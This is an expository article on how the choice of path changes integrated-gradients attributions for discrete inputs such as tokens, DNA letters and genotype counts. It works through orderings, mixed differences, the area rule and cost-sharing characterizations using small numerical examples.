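# Path dependence in integrated gradients with discrete inputs: jump points, orderings and averages over paths

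## Attribution along a path, and why discrete inputs do not supply one

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. The model, $f$, takes a list of input features (pixels, words, entries in a medical record) and returns a number, such as the probability of a diagnosis. An attribution method divides that number among the features, and each feature's share is its attribution, or credit. Many methods instead divide the change in output from a baseline to the actual input, where the baseline is a second input that represents the absence of information. The baseline might be a black image, or a sentence made up entirely of mask tokens, which are placeholders for hidden words in some language models.

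Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients, one of the best known of these methods, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It moves the input gradually from the baseline to its actual value and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes along the way. A black image, for example, can brighten smoothly into a photograph. But many inputs cannot change gradually. Nothing lies between the word "dull" and the word "good", or between the DNA letters A and G, so anyone applying the method to such inputs has to choose a route from one to the other, and different routes can divide the same change in output differently among the features.

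### The integrated gradients formula

Write $x$ for the actual input and $x'$ for the baseline. The credit of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, with every feature having completed the same fraction $\alpha$ of its total change. The partial derivative is the local slope, or how fast the output rises per unit of feature $i$ when the other features are held fixed. The integral averages that slope along the path, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the total change in feature $i$. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that this factor is the derivative of the path, the rate at which feature $i$ changes as $\alpha$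 grows.

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and then stays flat, so the average slope is ½ and the credit is $2 \times ½ = 1$, the whole change in output. The slope at the input is 0, so using it alone would give the feature no credit. The output of a neural network often flattens like this, which is the main reason for averaging slopes along a path instead of using only the slope at the input.

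In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000 because its output is more nonlinear.

Attributions also depend on the baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its features. If the baseline uses zero to represent a missing value, a patient's blood sugar reading of zero gets no credit, because $x_i - x'_i = 0$, even though such a reading would be fatal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares two baselines for $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. From (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit, since only that feature changes.

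For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros in place of each word. They acknowledged that this is not a valid input but defended it, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token of a diffusion language model. The model is trained to fill in masked words at every position, so it learns to treat the mask as "no information here". Models that learn only to predict the next word have no such token. Even a well-chosen baseline fixes only the starting point of the path. Masking swaps whole words, so a point a third of the way from the mask to a word is a mixture that this training never produces. The analysis below keeps one baseline and varies the path.

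### Credit along any path

The straight line is one route among infinitely many. A path is a function $\gamma(\alpha)$ with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, and the credit that feature $i$ collects along it is

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(\alpha)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha ,$$

the slope in feature $i$ times the speed at which feature $i$ is moving at that moment. On the straight line the speed is constant at $x_i - x'_i$, and the first formula comes back. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, require a path to be continuous and piecewise smooth. It may have corners, then, but no breaks, and the corners matter because they admit staircase routes, on which one feature travels its whole distance before the next one starts.

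Every such path has a property that goes by the name of completeness: the credits add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof takes two lines. By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes along the path is the sum of the features' contributions,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\bigl(\gamma(\alpha)\bigr) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(\alpha)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha),$$

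and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i A_i^{\gamma}.$$

This is the gradient theorem, the fundamental theorem of calculus for curves. The left side depends only on the endpoints, so the total is the same for every path, but the individual terms on the right can vary with the path.

Completeness is also a numerical check, since attributions that do not sum to the known total mean that more integration points are needed. Completeness requires two conditions that discrete inputs tend to break. First, the partial derivatives must exist along the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point to $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), where the straight line runs along the crease $x_1 = x_2$ and the partial derivatives exist nowhere on it. Second, the output must change continuously. If $f$ is 0 below $x = 0.5$ and 1 above it, the slope is zero wherever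 it exists, so the integral attributes nothing to the input even though the output rises by 1.

The path must also be a single connected one. A common shortcut resets one feature at a time to its baseline value, keeps the others at their actual values, and records the drop in output. For $f = x_1 x_2$ and baseline (0, 0), this gives each feature a credit of 1, so the credits sum to 2 when the output changes by only 1. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, measured this mismatch on a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. Integrating separately for each variant left a normalised gap of 0.39 with 10 integration points and 0.38 with 50, so adding points barely helped. Along one connected straight line between the variants' learned vectors, the gap fell from 0.052 to 0.011.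 The shortcut's credits do sum to the change in output when the model has no interactions between variants, but in the same study a version of the model restricted to additive effects predicted the disease less well.

A path is monotone if no feature ever moves back towards its baseline value. The straight line is monotone, and so are staircases that move each feature once. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, with baseline (1, 0) and input (1, 1), so that only $x_2$ differs. Suppose a path lowers $x_1$ to 0, raises $x_2$ to 1, then brings $x_1$ back up to 1. The output changes only on the last leg, so $x_1$ gets credit for the entire change even though it ends where it began. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that a non-monotone path can even give a feature negative credit in a model whose output never falls as any feature rises, which a monotone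 path cannot do. It also corrects an earlier claim about which methods satisfy the 2017 paper's axioms, made in that paper.

### Inputs with nothing in between

Discrete inputs come in several kinds, and they fail to supply a path for slightly different reasons.

- Words. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. A review can contain "dull" or "good" at a given position and nothing else that lies on the way from one to the other.
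- Unordered categories. Each position in a DNA sequence holds A, C, G or T, and each atom in a molecule has a type such as carbon or oxygen. No category comes before another, so even the direction of travel is arbitrary.
- On/off features. A bank's risk managers either apply a manual adjustment to a loss forecast or they do not.
- Counts. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a genetic variant. Counts have an order and sometimes a genuine middle value, but nobody carries 0.7 copies.

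A discrete feature jumps from one value to another with nothing in between. The jump time is the point on the path, from 0 to 1, where this happens, and the ordering is the sequence in which the features change. Suppose the input is "the plot drags" and the baseline is three mask tokens. If "drags" appears at time 0.2, "the" at 0.5 and "plot" at 0.9, the ordering is drags, the, plot, which is one of six possible orderings. Moving the second jump from 0.5 to 0.6 does not change any feature's credit, because the input is constant between jumps. If another feature changes smoothly in the meantime, the jump time does matter, because the smooth feature has a different value when the jump happens. A count that goes from 0 to 2 adds another choice, which is whether the path stops at 1.

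How badly the formula fails on these inputs depends on what the model does between the valid points. Some models have no output there. The genotype model of Niwarthana and colleagues, for example, looks up a learned vector for each of the values 0, 1 and 2. It has no vector for 0.7 copies, so it has no output or slope there, and the integral along the straight line in genotype space is undefined whatever 0.7 copies might mean biologically.

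Other models accept any number as input but respond in steps. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe bank forecasting systems that sort balances and loan attributes into buckets. The slope is then zero almost everywhere and undefined at the bucket boundaries, the same failure as with the step function above.

The lack of a path between discrete inputs is easiest to miss in neural networks for text. These networks turn each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, so they can compute an output and a gradient even for the average of the embeddings for "dull" and "good". Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that points on the straight line between two embeddings can lie far from the embedding of any real word. Such points are off-distribution, meaning they are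 unlike anything in the training data, which therefore does little to determine the model's behaviour there. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that in large language models a substantial part of the straight path lies in such regions.

In DNA models, a network's behavior away from the data can distort attributions. These models usually encode each letter as four numbers, a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest, so the four numbers always sum to 1 and every training example lies on one flat surface. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, reasoned that a network can behave arbitrarily off that surface without losing accuracy. In networks trained on artificial sequences, they found that about 5–15% of positions had gradients pointing more than 60 degrees away from the surface. Subtracting the average of the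 four gradient values at each position removes the component that points off the surface, and this brought the attributions closer to the patterns planted in the sequences.

The noise depends on the path. A straight line from all zeros to the letter G is off the surface until its last point, so the stray component of the gradient adds to the attribution along the way. A straight line from A to G lowers one number exactly as fast as it raises another, so it stays on the surface and the stray component cancels out of the position's total attribution. However, its halfway point is half A and half G, which no real sequence contains.

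In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) fed embeddings interpolated between words to pretrained language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. They found that the models treat these embeddings as meaningful, with a meaning distinct from that of either word. The models' behaviour between words is therefore not simply noise, but it can still be a problem for attribution. If the midpoint between a mask and "good" behaves like some third word, a straight path credits "good" partly for the model's reaction to that third word.

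### Jumping, or filling in the space

One way forward is to stay on the discrete points. Choose an ordering, change one feature at a time, and credit each feature with the output just after its jump minus the output just before. No slopes are necessary. With $z_0 = x'$, $z_n = x$ and one feature changing at each step, the credits sum to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[f(z_k) - f(z_{k-1})\bigr] = f(x) - f(x'),$$

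because every intermediate output appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Mei and Lin describe bank analysts doing exactly this under the name of walk analysis: they replace the inputs of last year's forecast with this year's, one at a time, and rerun the system after each replacement. Every ordering explains the full gap, and different orderings generally assign different amounts to the same input. Averaging equally over all of them gives the Shapley value.

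Jumping keeps each feature valid by itself but does not guarantee that the combinations are valid. In the banks' case, a new version of a model may need a data format that last year's portfolio file lacks, so a run that combines the two cannot execute. A language model can run on a sentence with half its words masked, but that input may be off-distribution if the model never saw masks in training.

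The other way is to integrate along a path through an extension, a continuous function that agrees with the model at every discrete input and is also defined between them. *Greedy PIG* (2023) builds one for on/off features by setting feature $i$ to $x'_i + s_i(x_i - x'_i)$, with $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Increasing all the $s_i$ together from 0 to 1 gives integrated gradients. The genotype team gets an extension by moving from allele counts to the learned vectors, where the network is differentiable.

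Extending a model to inputs between the valid ones also involves an arbitrary choice. Suppose a model has two on/off features and outputs 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The functions $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$ both match it at all four valid inputs. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the first gives each feature a credit of ½, while the second gives them ⅔ and ⅓. A trained network contains one particular extension, which training did little to determine. Niwarthana and colleagues note that two networks with identical outputs for every genotype can therefore produce different credits if their learned vectors differ.

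Mei and Lin suggest combining the two approaches by keeping code changes and yes-or-no decisions as jumps and integrating over quantities that vary smoothly, such as interest rates. The attributions still add up to the total change, provided the pieces of the path join end to end.

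## Why the path changes the credit

Four numbers are enough to see the effect. Take a model with two on/off features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and these outputs:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 3 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 2 | 9 |

The output rises by 9 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). If $x_1$ changes first, the output goes from 0 to 2 to 9, so $x_1$ gets a credit of 2 and $x_2$ gets 7. If $x_2$ changes first, the output goes from 0 to 3 to 9, so $x_1$ gets 6 and $x_2$ gets 3. The credits add up to 9 in both cases, as completeness requires, but which feature looks more important depends on the order.

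Feature $x_1$ gets 4 more by going second. To see where the 4 comes from, subtract its credit for going first, $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$, from its credit for going second, $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 9 - 2 - 3 + 0 = 4 .$$

This quantity is the mixed difference, the part of the change that needs both features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, split any output into pieces of this kind. In the table, $x_1$ alone adds 2, $x_2$ alone adds 3, and the pair adds a further 4. The 4 is credited to whichever feature moves second.

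Such pairs are common in language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where masking "never" flips a sentiment model's score from positive to negative. Methods that give each word a single score assign positive credit to both "never" and "fails", although the positive meaning comes from the two together.

### The area between two paths

The path also changes the credit when features move smoothly, with the area between two paths taking the place of the two orderings. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ can take any value from 0 to 1 and that $f$ has continuous second derivatives. Let two monotone paths run from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical axis. The feature that tends to move early is $x_1$ on the lower path and $x_2$ on the upper path. Let $l(x_1)$ and $u(x_1)$ be the heights of the lower and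 upper paths at $x_1$.

Feature 1 earns credit only while $x_1$ is moving, so vertical stretches of a path contribute nothing to it. Its credit along the lower path is therefore

$$A_1^{\text{lower}} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\bigl(x_1, l(x_1)\bigr)\,dx_1 ,$$

and the upper path has the same formula with $u$ in place of $l$. Subtracting gives

$$A_1^{\text{upper}} - A_1^{\text{lower}} = \int_0^1 \left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\bigl(x_1, u(x_1)\bigr) - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\bigl(x_1, l(x_1)\bigr)\right]dx_1 .$$

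The bracket is the change in the slope as $x_2$ rises from $l$ to $u$ with $x_1$ held still. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that change is the integral of the slope's own derivative with respect to $x_2$. So

$$A_1^{\text{upper}} - A_1^{\text{lower}} = \iint_{R} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2 ,$$

where $R$ is the region between the paths. This is a case of Green's theorem, which relates an integral around a closed curve to an integral over the area inside. The general theorem also covers paths that cross or double back, provided each piece of area counts with the right sign. Completeness settles feature 2: it loses exactly what feature 1 gains.

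The mixed second derivative in the integral measures how much steeper the output becomes in $x_1$ as $x_2$ increases. It is the mixed difference for an infinitely small square, and adding it up over the unit square gives $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$.

To apply this to the table, the model needs an extension. The simplest is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_1x_2 ,$$

the multilinear extension, which gives the expected output when each feature is independently on with probability $x_1$ or $x_2$. Its mixed derivative is 4 everywhere. The two staircases enclose the whole square, which has area 1, and the credits differ by $4 \times 1 = 4$, as before. The diagonal cuts the square in half, so it gives feature 1 a credit of $2 + 4 \times ½ = 4$ and feature 2 the remaining 5. Every other monotone path gives feature 1 something between 2 and 6.

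When the mixed derivative is constant, the shift in credit is that constant times the area between the paths. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) discusses an advertiser whose spending equals clicks times cost per click. Suppose clicks rise from 100 to 200 and the cost per click from $1 to $3, so spending rises by $500. The mixed derivative of a product is 1, and the two orderings enclose a rectangle of area $100 \times 2 = 200$. Clicks therefore get $100 if they change first and $300 if they change second. The straight line gives them $200, because for a product of two features it always gives the average of the two orderings.

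Another way to handle the disputed amount is to report it separately, as investment analysts do. When they compare a portfolio with a benchmark, they report one term for how the money was spread over asset classes, one for the returns within each class, and a third, the mixed difference, equal to the product of the two changes. Sun and Sundararajan find the third term uninformative and would rather divide it between the other two. But the first two terms don't depend on any ordering when the third is reported separately, and dividing it would make them depend on one.

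The area rule also explains why attribution methods use only monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues consider $f = x_1x_2$ and a path that goes clockwise around the edge of the unit square $n$ times before following the diagonal to (1, 1). Feature 1 gets $½ + n$ and feature 2 gets $½ - n$, because each lap encloses the square once. Averaging over paths like these can leave the credits undefined or infinite.

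### What the extension adds

For on/off features, the table determines the credits along each staircase, but the straight-line credits also depend on the extension's values inside the square. For example, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ agree at every corner but divide the credit differently. The area rule explains why, since the corners fix the total of the mixed derivative over the square but not how it is distributed. With $4x_1^2x_2$ as the last term of the extension, the mixed derivative is $8x_1$, so more of it lies below the diagonal. The straight-line credits move from 4 and 5 to about 4.67 and 4.33, and feature 1 now gets more credit than feature 2.

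The extension can even create path dependence where the table has none. The term $x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ is zero at all four corners, so it adds nothing to any mixed difference and doesn't change the credit under either ordering. Along the straight line, however, it moves a credit of 1/6 from feature 1 to feature 2.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn regard this sensitivity to shape as an advantage of integrated gradients. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), the straight line gives feature 1 a share of 100/101, whereas averaging over the two orderings gives each feature half. They find the equal split intuitively wrong, given how the function works. Their view is reasonable for a quantity that passes through the values between 0 and 2, but much less convincing for a word that is either present or masked. Since $x_1^{100}$ and $x_1$ are equal at 0 and 1, the exponent affects only how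 the function is extended to the values in between.

### More than two features

With three or more features, two paths no longer enclose a flat region, but they still form the rim of a surface. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, treat three features with Stokes' theorem, which extends Green's theorem to curved surfaces. They start from the vector field

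$$\vec F = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1},\, 0,\, 0\right),$$

because integrating it along a path gives the credit of feature 1 and nothing else. By Stokes' theorem, the difference between two paths is the total flow of the field's curl (a measure of its local rotation) through any surface that spans them. The curl has no component along the $x_1$ axis. Along the $x_2$ axis it equals the mixed derivative of $f$ in features 1 and 3, and along the $x_3$ axis it equals minus the mixed derivative in features 1 and 2, so only the mixed derivatives that involve feature 1 matter. The curvature of $f$ in $x_1$ alone does not appear.

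Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, gives the formula for any number of features. For paths $\gamma$ and $\delta$ with the same endpoints and a surface $\Sigma$ between them,

$$A_i^{\gamma} - A_i^{\delta} = \sum_{j \neq i} \iint_{\Sigma} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_i}\; dx_j \wedge dx_i .$$

The symbol $dx_j \wedge dx_i$ stands for the signed area of a small patch of the surface when projected onto the plane of features $i$ and $j$. Each pair of features makes its own contribution. If a pair's mixed derivative is constant, its contribution is that constant times the signed area between the projections of the two paths.

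Orderings have a discrete counterpart that needs no calculus. Take an ordering in which feature $i$ changes just before feature $j$, and swap the two. Let $S$ be the set of features that have already changed by then, and $f(S)$ the output at that point. The swap leaves every other feature's credit alone and moves

$$f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S)$$

from $j$ to $i$. Swaps of neighbours can turn any ordering into any other, so the difference between two orderings is a sum of mixed differences, one for each swap. Each mixed difference depends on what has already changed. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$, swapping the first two features makes no difference while $x_3$ is off, but it moves a credit of 1 once $x_3$ is on.

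### Models whose credits do not depend on the path

If every mixed difference is zero, the path has nothing to redistribute. Suppose the model is a sum of one-feature functions,

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i g_i(x_i) .$$

The slope in feature $i$ is $g_i'(x_i)$, whatever the other features are doing, so along any path

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 g_i'\bigl(\gamma_i(\alpha)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i) .$$

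The right-hand side depends only on the endpoints, so the credit is the same for every path, even when the functions $g_i$ are nonlinear. The result also holds for jumps, because changing feature $i$ alters the output by $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$ no matter when the change happens.

Cheng proves the converse for functions with continuous second derivatives on a rectangular region. If each feature's credit is the same on every path between any two endpoints, the function must be a sum of this kind. This follows from the area rule. If a mixed derivative were positive at some point, it would stay positive on a small rectangle around that point, and the two staircases around that rectangle would give different credits. The result also applies to one feature at a time. In $x_1^3 + x_2x_3$, the credit of $x_1$ is the same on every path, while the path determines how the product $x_2x_3$ is divided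 between $x_2$ and $x_3$.

Whether a model is additive can depend on which of its outputs one explains. Suppose the log odds of a classifier (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" over the probability of "no") are $2x_1 + 2x_2$. Every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) then gives each feature a credit of 2. If the features change one at a time, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.50 to 0.88 when one changes and to 0.98 when the other does, so the feature that changes first gets a credit of 0.38 and the other gets 0.10. The order matters because the probability flattens as it nears 1, which acts as a negative interaction between the features.

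### How strongly words interact

The choice of path determines which features get the credit for interactions, so it matters most where words or categories interact strongly. There is direct evidence that such interactions are strong in language models.

Kang and colleagues masked random subsets of the words or sentences in a text, recorded the model's output each time, and tried to predict those outputs from simple formulas. They used movie reviews with a small sentiment classifier, and two question-answering datasets with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Formulas that included interactions reconstructed the outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each word or sentence one score. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found a gain of roughly 15–25% over the LASSO, a linear model that also gives each feature one weight. As they added more masked examples,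 the formulas with interactions kept improving after the LASSO had stopped.

The plateau is the more informative result because every additive function of on/off features is linear. A linear fit that no longer improves with more data has therefore roughly reached the limit of what an additive explanation can do. The interactions were also fairly sparse, since about 200 terms were enough to match the full formula on the sentiment and image-captioning data. Path choice may therefore matter a lot for a few groups of words and very little for the rest. However, the random masks hide about half of the input, so some of the measured interactions may be reactions to heavily masked text that the model rarely receives otherwise.

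Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, make a stronger claim about transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer's attention step takes a weighted average of information from the tokens, with weights that sum to 1. If a text is one token repeated, the average is the same whether the token appears twice or ten times, whereas an additive model would add the token's weight each time. They use this to prove that a transformer without position information cannot represent an additive model of its tokens, apart from trivial cases. They also trained standard transformers, which do have position information, on artificial texts whose true log odds were a sum of word weights. When the text was "perfect" repeated, the transformers gave almost the same output however many times the word appeared, while simple fully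 connected networks learned the sum well.

However, the proof compares texts of different lengths, while a path from masks to words keeps the length fixed. At a fixed length, a transformer that gives all tokens equal attention could be additive, so the theorem does not rule out path-independent credits for a particular sentence. The masking experiments are more relevant because they vary the words at a fixed length.

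Path dependence can also come from parts of the input space where the model has seen little data. Ward and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees on 600 points clustered along the diagonal of a two-feature square, then explained 20 points on that diagonal. Averaging over the two orderings gave the features nearly equal credit. They got a similar result for the straight-line path using Generalized Integrated Gradients, a version of integrated gradients for models with sudden steps. When they retrained the model with 200 extra points scattered over the whole square, averaging over the orderings gave the first feature up to about 6 times the credit of the second, while the straight-line credits changed much less.

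The staircases run through the off-diagonal corners, where the extra points changed the model. Ward and colleagues conclude that the straight line is more robust when the data lie close to it, and that orderings are the right choice when a feature does change all at once. The shift in the orderings' credits was not just noise, though, because it resulted from the extra points bringing the model closer to the true probabilities in those corners.

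## Changing one discrete feature at a time

When every feature is discrete, a path is just a list of inputs $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$ that starts at the baseline and ends at the actual input. Suppose that only one feature jumps at each step, and call the one that jumps at step $k$ feature $i_k$. The credit of feature $i$ is the sum of the output changes at its own jumps:

$$A_i = \sum_{k:\, i_k = i} \bigl[f(z_k) - f(z_{k-1})\bigr].$$

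A feature can jump more than once. A count might rise from 0 to 1 early on and from 1 to 2 near the end, with other features changing in between. Each jump still changes exactly one feature, so the credits telescope to $f(x) - f(x')$ as before.

The path integral gives the same answer. Ward and colleagues point out that while a path changes only one feature, that feature gets the whole change in output. This still holds if a feature is rescaled. Replacing a price by its logarithm bends the straight line between two inputs and so changes the credit along it, but a path that changes one feature at a time still does so after the replacement, and its credits stay the same.

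Economists and banks used this procedure long before it was used in machine learning. Junike, Stier and Christiansen (2022), in *Sequential decompositions at their limit*, trace it back to 1973, when the economists Oaxaca and Blinder used it to explain wage gaps between groups. The procedure also works with many small jumps. For example, the value of a foreign share is the exchange rate times the share's price in its own currency. An analyst can split a year into days, update the exchange rate and then the price for each day, and add up the changes in value caused by each factor. The result depends on the order of the updates within each day, so $d$ factors give $d!$ versions.

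### Jump times and ties

Because the input is constant between jumps, only the order of the jumps affects the attribution, as long as no two features jump at the same time. If both features in the table jump at time 0.5, the output goes from 0 to 9 in one step, and the outputs along the path don't determine how to divide the 9 between the features. Such ties are easy to create by accident. For example, rounding each point on the straight line to the nearest valid input, which seems a natural way to make integrated gradients discrete, makes every on/off feature jump at 0.5, so they all tie.

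Simultaneous jumps also make the average over all update orders harder to compute. Junike and colleagues study the limit of this average as the time intervals shrink towards zero. If no two factors ever jump together, the limit takes little computation and doesn't require going through the $d!$ orders. If factors can jump together, this shortcut is not available in general.

When the straight line meets steps in several features at once, Generalized Integrated Gradients splits the credit by averaging over all the orders in which the features could cross their steps. In the table, this rule would give $x_1$ a credit of 4 and $x_2$ a credit of 5. Computing the average for $n$ features requires the model's output in all $2^n$ regions around the meeting point, so Ward and colleagues suggest sampling.

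Another rule would divide the 9 in proportion to what each feature adds by itself. Since $x_1$ alone adds 2 and $x_2$ alone adds 3, they would get 3.6 and 5.4. This rule violates additivity, the requirement that the credits for a sum of two models equal the sum of the credits for each. Split the running example into $2x_1 + 4x_1x_2$ and $3x_2$. In the first part, $x_2$ adds nothing by itself, so the rule gives all 6 to $x_1$. The second part gives 3 to $x_2$. The summed credits are therefore 6 and 3 instead of 3.6 and 5.4. Additivity matters for models whose outputs are sums, such as ensembles of decision trees, because users can explain each tree separately and add up the results.

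### How many routes there are

With $n$ on/off features there are $n!$ orderings, which is 3,628,800 for 10 features and about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for a 20-word sentence.

Counts that move one unit at a time have more routes. A route from all zeros to $(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is a sequence of $x_1 + \dots + x_n$ unit steps, of which $x_i$ belong to feature $i$. Swapping two steps of the same feature changes nothing, so the number of different routes is

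$$\frac{(x_1 + \dots + x_n)!}{x_1!\cdots x_n!}.$$

A person with two copies of one genetic variant and one copy of another has $3!/(2!\,1!) = 3$ routes, because the single copy can come first, last or between the other two. Ten variants with two copies each give about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ routes, compared with 3.6 million if each count jumps straight from 0 to 2.

There are far fewer distinct inputs than routes, because many routes pass through the same inputs. Ten on/off features have 1,024 combinations, and ten counts from 0 to 2 have 59,049. Once the model's output is known for each combination, the change at every step of every route is the difference between two of these outputs. Junike and colleagues mention this reduction from order $d!$ to order $2^d$ for the average over orderings. A 20-word sentence still needs about a million model runs.

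The range of a feature's possible credits can be found without checking every ordering. Any set $S$ of other features can come before feature $i$, so the lowest and highest credits for $i$ are the smallest and largest values of $f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)$ over all such $S$. In the table, these are 2 and 6 for $x_1$.

### Detours through a third category

A DNA position that starts at A and ends at G can pass through C on the way. If nothing else changes in the meantime, the detour cancels:

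$$[f(C) - f(A)] + [f(G) - f(C)] = f(G) - f(A).$$

The effect of a detour through C does not cancel if another feature jumps while the position is at C. Let $x_1$ in the table be a position, with A in place of 0 and G in place of 1. Suppose the model's output for C is 5 when $x_2 = 0$ and 4 when $x_2 = 1$. If the position changes from A to C, then $x_2$ changes from 0 to 1, and then the position changes from C to G, the outputs are 0, 5, 4 and 9. The position gets $5 + 5 = 10$ and $x_2$ gets $-1$. Without the detour, the position gets 2 and $x_2$ gets 7 if the position changes first, and they get 6 and 3 if $x_2$ changes first.

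The position's credit of 10 is 8 more than it gets by jumping straight to G before $x_2$ changes. That 8 is a mixed difference between $x_2$ and the change from C to G:

$$f(G,1) - f(C,1) - f(G,0) + f(C,0) = 9 - 4 - 2 + 5 = 8 .$$

The credit of $x_2$ is now its effect in a sequence containing C, which appears in neither the baseline nor the input. An analyst could choose the third category so that a feature looks important or harmful because of its effect in a sequence unrelated to the one being explained.

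Averaging over orderings does not remove the problem if the path still has to stop somewhere. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) considers a system at three successive times. The output changes over the two intervals add up to the overall change, but an input's averaged credits for the two intervals need not add up to its averaged credit for the overall change, because each calculation involves different mixtures of old and new values. The same happens in the DNA example with a stop at C while $x_2$ is still off. Averaging the two orderings after the stop gives the position a total of 6 and $x_2$ a total of 3, instead of the 4 and 5 that a direct change gives.

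Requiring a monotone path rules out such detours. In the encoding that uses one number per letter, the number for C rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so the detour is not monotone. A path from zero copies to two that passes through one is monotone, because the count only increases.

### Every additive rule is an average of routes

The theory of cost sharing in economics studies which rules for dividing a total are possible. Several people each order some quantity of a good, producing the orders $x$ costs $C(x)$ in total, and a rule divides this cost among them. People correspond to features, quantities to feature values, cost to the model's output, and an empty order to the baseline. Besides additivity, the theory often requires that a person whose order never affects the cost pays nothing, which is called the dummy rule.

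*The additivity and dummy axioms in the discrete cost sharing model* (Wang, 1999) shows that, for whole-number quantities, the cost-sharing rules satisfying both axioms are exactly the weighted averages of rules that raise the quantities one unit at a time and charge each step's added cost to the person whose quantity rose. The theorem assumes that an empty order costs nothing, a larger order never costs less, and nobody pays a negative share. The weights can depend on the quantities but not on the cost function.

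Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, derive this result from a more general one that does not assume the dummy rule. They use labelled chains. A chain is a list of increasing orders from zero to $x$, and a step may raise several quantities at once. Each step has a label naming the one person who pays for all of it, with different people on neighbouring steps. They prove that every additive rule is a weighted average of labelled chains. For the running example there are six:

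| Chain | Who pays for each step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) → (1,1) | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| (0,0) → (1,1) | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| (0,0) → (1,0) → (1,1) | 1, then 2 | 2 | 7 |
| (0,0) → (1,0) → (1,1) | 2, then 1 | 7 | 2 |
| (0,0) → (0,1) → (1,1) | 2, then 1 | 6 | 3 |
| (0,0) → (0,1) → (1,1) | 1, then 2 | 3 | 6 |

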